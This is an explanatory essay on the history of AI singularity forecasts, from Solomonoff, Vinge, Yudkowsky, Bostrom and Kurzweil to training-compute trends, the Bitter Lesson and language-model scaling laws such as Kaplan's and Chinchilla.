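Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Money buys more researchers as computing gets cheaper, and computing gets cheaper faster as the number of researchers grows. Solomonoff set A at 0.17, so x would double every four years if the community stayed at its original size, and every two years if it were twice as large.

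Because each process speeds up the other, c reaches infinity at a definite time. Spending $10 million a year on machines worth $100 million makes R equal to 0.1, and the infinity point comes about 11 years after the start, in 2036. By these equations, the community takes almost ten years to grow tenfold, then a little over one more year to reach infinity. Ten times the budget shortens the wait only to 4.6 years, and a tenth of the budget lengthens it only to 21.5 years.

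Solomonoff knew that an infinity usually means the equations have stopped being valid, so he instead projected a community at least 100 times the original size. He compared this to receiving a century of advances, including relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and computers, in a single year. He admitted that continued price falls would require undiscovered technologies, for which he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

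He gave no evidence for his weakest assumption, that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate at which computing improves. The 2036 date also depends on the general theory being ready by the time the hardware is cheap. If the vaguest interval is taken as ten years, his intervals put the last milestone between 2022 and 2076, and nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about how long the theory would take.

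### Vinge's window

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did more than anyone to make "singularity" the name for this event. John von Neumann had used the word earlier, in a conversation recalled by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, when he spoke of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, narrowed the term to the creation of intelligence greater than human. He thought that without such intelligence, people would get only a glut of technical riches.

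Vinge saw four possible routes: intelligent computers, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Three of them depended largely on better hardware, and he based his date mainly on the steady growth of computing power. A fellow writer had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

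Vinge gave no calculation for his range of dates, but he reported on a workshop held in 1992 by the supercomputer company Thinking Machines. Most participants agreed with Moravec that computers were 10 to 40 years from matching the brain, which means 2002 to 2032, close to Vinge's range. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. Closing that gap would take about fifty years if computing power doubled every 18 months.

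Vinge distinguished "weakly superhuman" minds, which are only faster than human minds, from "strongly superhuman" ones, which think in ways that speed alone cannot produce. Bostrom's weak superintelligence is like the first kind. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand dog years, would ever reach a human insight.

He also predicted that if no singularity were coming, hardware growth would level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. Computing power per dollar kept rising well past that point. But ordinary design software was enough to sustain the growth, so its continuation is weak evidence about whether machines would go on to outthink their designers.

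In 1998, Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen replied, and Vinge answered them. Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, had little doubt that human-level AI would come, but doubted that it would immediately lead to something much smarter. He argued that plenty of human-level minds were already studying intelligence and had not made themselves superhuman. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Eliezer Yudkowsky's long reply, *Singularity Analysis*, treats More's objection as the question of whether human-level AI implies superhuman AI.

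### Yudkowsky's series and hyperbolic growth

Yudkowsky, later a leading writer on the dangers of AI, joined this argument at 17. In a short summary of the singularity on the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (1996) wrote that computer power doubles every two years, but that if the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers, it doubles every two *subjective* years, as the researchers experience them. Two days later Yudkowsky announced an essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, that opened with the same idea.

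Suppose that artificial researchers reach human speed and take two years to double the speed of computers. They now think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, and the one after that takes three. The total is:

**2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years**

Every doubling uses up half of the time that remains before the four years are over, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. The table compares this with ordinary exponential growth at the same starting rate:

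| Speed compared with the start | Fixed two-year doubling | Two subjective years per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 years | 2 years |
| 4 times | 4 years | 3 years |
| 8 times | 6 years | 3.5 years |
| 16 times | 8 years | 3.75 years |
| 1,024 times | 20 years | 3.996 years |
| About a million times | 40 years | 2 minutes short of 4 years |

A quantity that grows exponentially has a constant doubling time. It eventually exceeds any given size but never becomes infinite. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks as the quantity grows, and the quantity becomes infinite at a particular date. Exponential growth follows ds/dt = k × s, while Yudkowsky's series is a stepwise version of the hyperbolic equation ds/dt = k × s². If the researchers got each small speedup immediately, instead of waiting for a full doubling, their speed would become infinite after about 2.9 years.

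Physical limits would end the curve before any real computer became infinitely fast. Even short of infinite speed, the series predicts a thousandfold speedup in under four years instead of twenty.

The essay's date for the singularity depends on when computers match the human brain, and therefore on the usual estimate of the brain's computing power. In the version Hanson quoted in 1998, computers reached human equivalence around 2035. A later version, copied in the 2005 blog post *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity*, gave 2021, based on current computer speeds, their doubling time and the power of the brain.

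The day after the first post, Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that the step from calendar years to subjective years needed an argument. He had already pointed out that the difficulty of getting smarter might rise so quickly that smarter beings would take longer to improve. Yudkowsky thought the series avoided this problem, but it does so only by assuming that every doubling takes the same amount of work.

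Dropping that assumption shows how much it matters. If each doubling needs *f* times as much work as the one before, the total time becomes:

**2 ÷ (1 − f/2) years, for f below 2**

The answer is Yudkowsky's four years if *f* is 1, and eight years if *f* is 1.5. If *f* is 2, the extra work cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two calendar years and growth is only exponential. Above 2, progress slows even though the researchers keep getting faster.

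Two years later, Hanson (1998) tested the model against history in *Singularity*. If the number of minds determines the rate of progress, computing should have improved for centuries as the population grew, but it did not. If the number of hardware researchers determines the rate, doubling their number next year should halve the doubling time, but Hanson did not expect this to happen.

Yudkowsky (1998) answered that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback, not to be a plausible scenario. He wrote that nothing justified assuming that doubling would continue forever at two-year or 18-month intervals, or that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He nonetheless considered the series pessimistic, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. His confidence rested instead on his belief that, given a computer as powerful as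 the brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could create a superhuman intelligence within five years, with the singularity following between an hour and a year later. This was a forecast about software, and he supported it only with his belief in his own ability. He later declared everything he had written before 2003 obsolete.

### Bostrom's case for software

Bostrom treated hardware and software separately. His dates for hardware to match the brain ranged from 2004 to 2024, depending on the doubling time and on which estimate of the brain's processing power he used. For the upper estimate, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, then rounded the product, 2.5 × 10¹⁷, to 10¹⁷. He thought the true value could hardly be much higher but might be much lower, because many neurons often have to fire together to make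 a signal stand out from the noise.

On software, Bostrom argued that programmers could copy how the brain learns without copying the knowledge it holds. Experimenters had rerouted nerves in newborn ferrets so that the hearing part of the cortex received signals from the eyes, and that part became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. When children suffer damage to one area of the cortex, other areas can often take over. Bostrom inferred that the cortex is largely a general-purpose learner and that little specific knowledge is innate to it. A programmer would then need only a few learning rules, a suitable initial structure and a rich supply of sensory data. He therefore thought neuroscientists might know enough for this by 2012.

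This reasoning has held up better than the predicted date. The systems that later transformed AI did learn mostly from data. But they learned through backpropagation, which calculates how each connection in a network contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Bostrom had set this method aside as biologically unrealistic and poorly suited to networks of more than a few thousand neurons. Software progress came once researchers had much larger computers and data sets on which to use this existing technique.

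Bostrom revisited his forecast in several postscripts. In 2000 he thought hardware was ahead of schedule, because IBM expected its Blue Gene machine to exceed 10¹⁵ operations per second around 2005. The fastest machine in October 2005 reached about a quarter of that speed. In 2008 he clarified that by offering "the case for" superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century in his abstract, he had not meant that there was no case against it. He put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

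### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought these ideas to their largest audience. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treated Moore's law as a recent episode in a process that began with the first cells. Kurzweil argued that evolution uses the products of one stage to create the next, so each stage comes faster than the last, and that technology continues this process.

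Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide, but he expected computing to keep improving. In his account, a technology grows exponentially until it exhausts its potential, and then another takes over. Integrated circuits were the fifth such technology in computing, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors.

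As evidence, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 well-known machines from the twentieth century. The doubling time had fallen from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966 and one year by 2001. He called this double exponential growth. It is faster than exponential growth, but unlike hyperbolic growth it never becomes infinite at a particular date, because the doubling time shrinks without reaching zero. Kurzweil said that his singularity was not a mathematical one. He expected growth to stay finite and only look like a rupture to people who could not keep up.

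His best-known figure extends this to progress in general. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, he wrote, progress in the twenty-first century will equal about 20,000 years at the year-2000 rate. That total counts each decade at the rate reached by its end, whereas a smoothly rising rate gives about 15,000 years. The difference is minor, but the assumption of doubling is a problem because there is no agreed unit for measuring progress in general. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his forecasts, quotes Kurzweil as attributing disbelief to "unexamined intuition", which leads people to expect change at the pace they have recently experienced.

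In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ calculations per second for the brain, a hundred times Moravec's figure, and considered it a cautious estimate. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that level around 2020. He also expected brain scanning to reveal how the brain's regions work, allowing a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029. The nine-year gap is his allowance for developing the software, and it depends on neuroscience also advancing at the exponential rate he expected.

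The date for the singularity itself, 2045, has a less obvious source. The research group AI Impacts reconstructed the calculation in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*:

1. The combined power of all human brains is about 10²⁶ calculations per second, or 10¹⁶ for each of ten billion people.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world will spend $10¹² a year on computing. New machines will then add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second every year, as much as all human brains together.
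3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶.

With the same spending, the machines built in a single year of the mid-2040s would have a billion times the computing power of all human brains combined. Kurzweil chose this as the point where life would change beyond recognition. He could have chosen a factor of a thousand, or parity, which would have put the singularity in the early 2030s. AI Impacts describes his date as a hardware extrapolation combined with a guess about how much computation would disrupt society.

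The date also depends on the doubling time continuing to fall. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings, so price-performance must double every five months to get there in about thirteen years. With the one-year doubling that Kurzweil saw in 2001, the same growth would take until the 2060s.

Kurzweil has kept to his date for the singularity. *The Prophet*, a review in The New Republic of his later book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, describes him as more confident than before and his concept as "somewhat hard to pin down by design". That vagueness now makes it harder to interpret claims that the singularity has begun, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, both made in 2026. Altman added that it was part of one continuing exponential with no decisive tipping point, which fits Kurzweil's meaning of the word far better than Yudkowsky's series.

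### S-curves, complexity and diminishing returns

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objected to both Kurzweil's data and his curves. Besides the chart of computers, Kurzweil had plotted milestones in the history of life and technology, which seem to come closer together over time. People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, so any list of milestones will tend to crowd towards the present. Kurzweil answered that fifteen lists from different sources showed the same pattern. But the lists were all compiled at about the same time, so they could easily share the same bias. The chart of computers is much better evidence, since the speed and price of a machine do not depend on a historian's judgement.

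Modis's other objection was that natural growth processes follow S-curves, which start out exponentially, slow down as they approach a limit and then level off. The early part of an S-curve is very hard to tell from an exponential. Even when growth has reached a tenth of its limit, it is only about 10% below the pure exponential, a gap that is almost invisible on Kurzweil's logarithmic graphs. So a century of good data cannot show that the limit is far away.

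Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, and his law holds that a new technology starts when the old one flattens. This happened four times in computing before 2001. Those transitions are a reasonable basis for expecting another, but they do not guarantee that a successor will be ready in time or improve as fast. The law would also be hard to refute if it allowed a pause of any length between technologies.

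In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves were more concerned with software. They argued that science meets a "complexity brake": the more researchers learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they find they need. Understanding would therefore slow down while hardware sped up. Kurzweil replied that the brain's design cannot be that complicated, because it must fit in the genome, which he estimated at about 50 million bytes after compression. He attributed much of the brain's apparent complexity to the repetition of simple patterns and to learning.

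A short design can still be very hard to discover, so the size of the genome is not enough to estimate how long the search will take. But Allen and Greaves also assumed that human-level software would require a deep scientific understanding of human thought. Engineers built the AI systems of the 2020s without that understanding, by training large networks on enormous amounts of data, and could not explain the resulting abilities in detail. The complexity brake may well apply to neuroscience but not to AI.

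Diminishing returns threaten the feedback loop itself. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that good ideas become harder to find as research proceeds, and that a process with many inputs can go no faster than its slowest input. Chipmaking is a standard example of ideas becoming harder to find. Economists have estimated that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

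There were about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so each one took roughly 14% more research than the last. Setting *f* to 1.14 lengthens Yudkowsky's series only from four years to 4.7. To cancel the gain from faster researchers, ideas would have to become harder to find several times faster than they did in chipmaking.

Slow inputs limit growth far more. Suppose each doubling also requires six months to build a factory, and faster thinking can't shorten this. The doubling times then have no finite sum. The doubling time never falls below six months, however fast the researchers become, so growth ends up exponential rather than runaway, though still four times faster than Moore's law.

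History is only a partial test, because computers have helped to design computers for decades. Sullivan (1998), another contributor to the Extropians list, pointed out that engineers use each chip to design a faster one, so Moore's law was never the work of "constant, unenhanced" minds. Hanson observed that computer aids had made engineers more capable without speeding up Moore's law, because the design work had also become harder.

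Yudkowsky came to accept much of this. In his later essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagines giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, and rejects the idea that chips would then double every 1.8 months, because the engineers would still think at human speed. If computers do a fifth of the work of designing a chip, making them infinitely fast shortens the job by only a fifth. The chip industry's record is therefore weak evidence about a world in which machines do all of the work. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he eventually named the key issue as the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. This is essentially the quantity his first version had assumed to be constant.

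Such returns are hard to measure, partly because the answer depends on the scale. A post from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, shows computer chess ratings rising in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. The post cites this as evidence that exponential inputs bring only linear gains in ability. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 100 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8, so the same record also shows exponential growth in odds and can support either side of the debate.

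In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson noted that computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century, while consumption per person had doubled roughly every 35 years. Over fifty years, those rates multiply computing power about 30 million times and consumption less than three times. Rapid growth in hardware evidently need not spread to the rest of the economy. The comparison is weaker evidence about machines that could replace human labour outright, since no computer of that period could do so.

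### Religious readings

Critics have long noted that the singularity resembles a religious prophecy. The fullest study of the resemblance is *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), by the scholar of religion Robert Geraci. He found that the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Both describe people trapped in a flawed world and failing bodies, and both predict that a transformation will soon come, after which purified minds will live on in new bodies or in none. Yudkowsky's announcement of his 1996 essay fits the pattern closely. It offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible.

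Some transhumanists saw a danger of treating the singularity like a religious belief. In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's paper, Max More thought the idea drew some of its power from Christian hopes for the end of the world. Anders Sandberg complained that people ended conversations by saying that the world after the singularity was unknowable, much as believers appeal to the will of God.

The religious reading does not settle whether the forecasts are true, because a person can believe something for emotional reasons and still be right. It also fits some authors badly. Vinge considered human extinction a real possibility and wrote that he would sometimes rather view these events from a thousand years away. The reading does give a reason to look closely at the steps that go beyond the evidence. Kurzweil's hopes would not change his data on prices, but they could influence his inference from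 those prices to a transformed human life in 2045.

### Hardware overhang

Vinge had mentioned in passing that software for a thinking machine would probably take many false starts, so the machine would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. People who doubted the singularity often granted that hardware would match the brain within decades but insisted that software would take much longer. In 2010 Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg, both then working on the risks of advanced technology, pointed out that such a delay would make human-level AI arrive more suddenly.

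The reason is a hardware overhang, in which far more hardware exists than human-level software would need. If the software is ready when the best supercomputer first reaches Bostrom's upper figure of 10¹⁷ operations per second, that machine, which costs perhaps $100 million, can run one artificial mind at human speed. Other people have time to react while computing slowly gets cheaper. If the software comes 15 years later, and computing power per dollar has doubled every 18 months, the same money runs about a thousand such minds, or one mind a thousand times as fast, and after a 30-year delay it runs about a million minds.

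The jump is possible because trained machines can be copied. Solomonoff had noted in 1985 that training a very intelligent machine may be expensive, but training the next one costs very little because its owner can copy over the first machine's memory. A society that takes twenty years to educate one scientist could add thousands of artificial ones in the time it takes to copy files. If they then worked on AI, the feedback loop that Good described would begin with thousands of machines instead of one.

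According to this argument, slow progress in software delays the change, but each year of delay in which hardware keeps improving also makes the change faster once it comes. This contradicts the common intuition that slow software progress is safer because it gives people more time. Slower growth in hardware would make the change slower.

The size of the overhang depends on why the software is late. If researchers are missing an idea that would work on modest computers, surplus computing power can build up for decades before someone finds that idea. If they need huge computers to develop the software at all, as Moravec believed, they will use new hardware as soon as they can afford it, and the overhang will stay small.

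Even then, some overhang could remain, because developing a mind can take much more computing power than running one. A human brain takes about 30 years to learn what an expert knows. A machine that learned the same things in one month would have to process information more than 300 times as fast as the brain. The same hardware could then run more than 300 copies of the resulting mind at human speed.

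## 2012 to 2022: training compute and scaling laws

Moravec and the forecasters who followed him compared the speed of computers with that of the brain. In the 2010s, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, made training compute a more informative quantity. Training compute is the total number of operations in the long calculation that adjusts a network's parameters until its outputs fit the data. The finished parameters are most of the program, so researchers began to ask how much training compute a capable model needs. A slow machine can reach the same total by running for longer.

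The change also made hardware and software progress, which Bostrom had forecast separately, harder to tell apart. When a program's abilities come mostly from training, a laboratory can improve its software partly by buying more hardware.

The turning point was AlexNet, an image-recognition network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto. In 2012 it won the field's main contest by a wide margin. They trained it for five to six days on two graphics processing units (GPUs), video-game chips that do many simple calculations at once. The run took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A brain working at Moravec's rate, about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in Grace's conversion, would do that much computation in under five hours. The two GPUs together had at most a tenth of that speed, which was enough because training did not have to run as fast as a brain.

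### Measuring training compute

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as *AI and Compute*, tracked the compute of single training runs. OpenAI's researchers thought this number more likely to match the power of the best models than the speed of one chip or the size of the largest data centre. Where they knew a network's design, they counted operations directly:

**training compute = examples × passes through the data × multiply-adds per example × 2 × 3**

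The 2 is there because a multiply-add is two operations. The 3 is there because calculating how to adjust the network's parameters takes about twice as much work as processing the example. AlexNet was trained with 90 passes over 1.2 million images, and processing each image took 750 million multiply-adds, which gives a total of about 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

For other systems, OpenAI multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the training run and the share of peak speed that programs use, usually a third. This gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations for AlexNet, close to the other method's result. OpenAI aimed to be accurate within a factor of two or three.

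Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, training compute rose 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, it would have risen about sixfold over the same period. OpenAI later extended the analysis back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. The field's booms and busts in funding barely affected that rate.

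Later data did not support the 3.4-month doubling time. If that trend had continued to early 2022, the largest training runs would have used more than 10²⁷ FLOP. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) found a trend for the largest models that ended at 8 × 10²³ FLOP, thousands of times lower. OpenAI had used data on 15 systems, while this paper covered 123, published between 1952 and 2022, and divided them into three groups. Before 2010, training compute doubled every 21.3 months. After 2010, it doubled every 5.7 months for ordinary models. From late 2015, companies also trained a separate group of models with roughly a hundred times more compute, and the compute used for this group doubled every 9.9 months.

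The grouping explains why earlier measurements disagreed. OpenAI drew one line from ordinary models up to AlphaGo Zero, which belongs to the group of large models, so the line was too steep. Another analyst, Alex Lyzhov, found that GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and concluded that growth had stalled. His comparison was within the group of large models, which has very few members.

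But the grouping is uncertain. Sevilla and colleagues picked the 16 large models by intuition and found a statistical rule for the choice afterwards. When they looked only at record-setting models, growth was equally fast before and after September 2015. The research group Epoch AI, which Sevilla and several co-authors later founded, leaves out AlphaGo Zero and the closely related AlphaGo Master because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce data.

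Epoch AI's newer estimates are close to the rate for ordinary models. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. Its November 2026 dashboard, *Trends in AI*, gives a factor of five a year since 2020 for the leading language models.

| Source | Models | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | All sizes | 1952 to 2010 | 21.3 months |
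| OpenAI | Well-known results | 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Ordinary models | 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale models | 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | AI models generally | Since 2010 | 5.6 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading language models | Since 2020 | 5.2 months |

The most recent data points are the least certain, because the leading laboratories no longer publish the details that these methods need. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Epoch AI's trend implies about ten-thousandfold growth since then, so a run on that trend in 2026 would use well over 10²⁶ FLOP. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often far less. That figure includes the later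 stages of training, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A few of the models may have used much more, so the trend for the very largest runs may still be right. But some of the models under 10²⁶ FLOP were among the most capable of their time, so training compute evidently no longer ranks models as well as OpenAI hoped in 2018.

### Cheaper chips, larger budgets and longer runs

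Chips improved far too slowly to explain training compute doubling every five or six months. Epoch AI estimated price-performance by dividing the combined top speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. From 2023 to 2025, price-performance rose 49% a year (likely range 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years, about the pace of Moore's law. It barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

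Spending rose much faster. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a range of 2.0 to 3.1. The bottom of that range is above the top of the range for chips. The 2026 dashboard puts cost growth at 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by 1.49, the yearly factor for cheaper computing, gives 5.2, close to the measured 5-fold growth in training compute. The match is partly luck, because the figures cover different periods. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth.

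*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), puts the growth of compute per dollar at 1.5 times a year and the growth of investment at 2.5 times. Over a decade, growth in compute per dollar multiplies compute by 58, and growth in investment multiplies it by about 9,500. AI budgets had shrunk in Moravec's early career, but after 2012 rising budgets accounted for most of the growth in compute, which a forecast based only on price-performance would have missed.

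Longer runs are the third source of growth in training compute. Using the same chips for twice as long doubles the training compute without buying more chips, although the company gives up other uses of them. In a separate breakdown of growth since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips per run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the chip count contributed about 40%, run length a third and chip speed the rest. Some of the gain in chip speed also came from extra spending, because faster chips cost more. Nvidia's GB300 is about 200 times as fast as its P100 from 2016, but costs 5.5 times as much.

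Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) more directly separates the contributions of spending, price-performance and longer training runs to the growth in training compute. Spending grew 2.6 times a year and price-performance 1.35 times a year, which multiply to 3.5 times a year. Epoch AI then reported that training compute grew 4.5 times a year. Longer training runs explain at least part of the remaining factor of 1.3.

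| Estimate | Price-performance | Spending | Longer runs | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, 2025 | 1.35× | 2.6× | Up to about 1.3× | 4.5× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.49× | 3.5× | Not separate | 5× |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | 1.5× | 2.5× | Not separate | About 4× |

Longer training runs will probably be the first source of growth in training compute to end. Epoch AI judges that runs beyond about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects the leading models to reach that length around 2027. A long run commits a company to the methods it had at the start. Redwood Research points out that the faster methods improve, the more a company loses by waiting for an old run to finish.

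### The Bitter Lesson

Companies spent this money because they expected larger runs to give better models. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that seventy years of AI research showed that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". By general methods he meant search, which tries many possibilities, and learning.

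Sutton described the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers first built their own knowledge of the problem into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at once, but the gains levelled off, and a simpler method using much more computation eventually outperformed it. Sutton attributed this to the falling cost of computing. Researchers with a fixed amount of computation can improve a program only by adding knowledge, so most projects try that. But far more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than one project, and hand-built knowledge often makes a program harder to scale up. Moravec made a similar argument in 1976, and Sutton added examples from the four decades since.

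The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), that the successful methods relied heavily on human ingenuity. Image-recognition networks such as AlexNet use convolution, which applies the same small filter across an image. People designed that structure because a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture. People also collected and labelled the training images. On this view, human knowledge moved from the program's rules into the network's design and data, and computation gets credit for work that people did.

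Sutton himself had mentioned convolution as one of the few built-in ideas that modern vision systems kept. An experiment at Google provided a better reply a year later. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut images into patches and fed them to a transformer, a network design from language processing with very little built-in knowledge of images. The transformer did worse than good convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on 300 million. Building in convolution was useful when data and compute were scarce, but a model with enough of both could do without it.

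This reply works less well for data, because people still choose what a model learns from. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models using combinations of public data sets and training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. The tests were easy and the runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the proportions may differ for large models. Still, the results suggest that much of the benefit attributed to scale depends on people's careful work on the data.

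Testing a new idea can also take little compute. OpenAI estimated that the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used about 1/20,000 as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. So although Sutton's lesson is a good guide to which ideas succeed in the long run (those that keep improving with more computation), it doesn't imply that computation alone will produce them.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law gives a formula, which Sutton did not, for how much a larger training run would help. Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The average over a large body of text is the pretraining loss. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

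In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, trained many language models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. When they divided compute well between model size and data, the loss followed a simple curve:

**loss = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05**

Here C is training compute and C₀ is a constant. Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, the relationship is a straight line. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a millionfold increase in compute. Training compute would rise that much in less than nine years if it grew fivefold a year. If it grew only because chips got cheaper, at 49% a year, it would take about 35 years.

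Kaplan and colleagues also used the law to recommend that developers with ten times the compute train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much data. Developers followed this advice and built very large models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind found that this advice was wrong, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

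**loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28**

No model can remove the first term, because text is never fully predictable. The second shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grows. Since the two exponents are similar, it is best to increase model size and data at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, each should grow about 3.2-fold. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the earlier error partly to Kaplan's team not adjusting the training schedule to the length of each run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have.

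To test their result, they trained a model named Chinchilla with the same budget as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters. A standard approximation gives the compute for both:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The 6 is the 2 × 3 from OpenAI's counting method, since each parameter takes part in about one multiply-add per token.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Loss from the formula |
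|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.94 |

A thousand chips that each sustain 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would take about 68 days to train Chinchilla. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.5% correctly and Gopher 60%. A small difference in loss accompanied this large difference in exam results, and the formula probably overstates the difference in loss. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from the paper's graphs and found a better fit with exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. Their fit gives losses of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, and it agrees more closely with the rule of equal growth than the original fit did.

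Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. If a developer keeps that ratio, training compute is about 120 × N², where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large needs a hundred times the compute. Estimating a future model's training compute from its size therefore requires predicting how much data it will use, and a wrong ratio can change the estimate substantially. The ratio is also chosen to minimise only training compute. A smaller model costs less to run, so a developer with many users may train one on more tokens per parameter. Redwood Research suspected that xAI had done this with Grok 3, which seemed much smaller than the best size for its training budget.

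### From loss to abilities

A scaling law lets a laboratory train a few small models and predict the loss of a large one before paying to train it. Genewein and colleagues consider such laws highly predictive over a limited range, though researchers have also found cases where the simple curves fail. Even with an exact prediction of the loss, researchers would not know when a model will write a correct proof or finish a week's programming, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens have little to do with proofs or programming.

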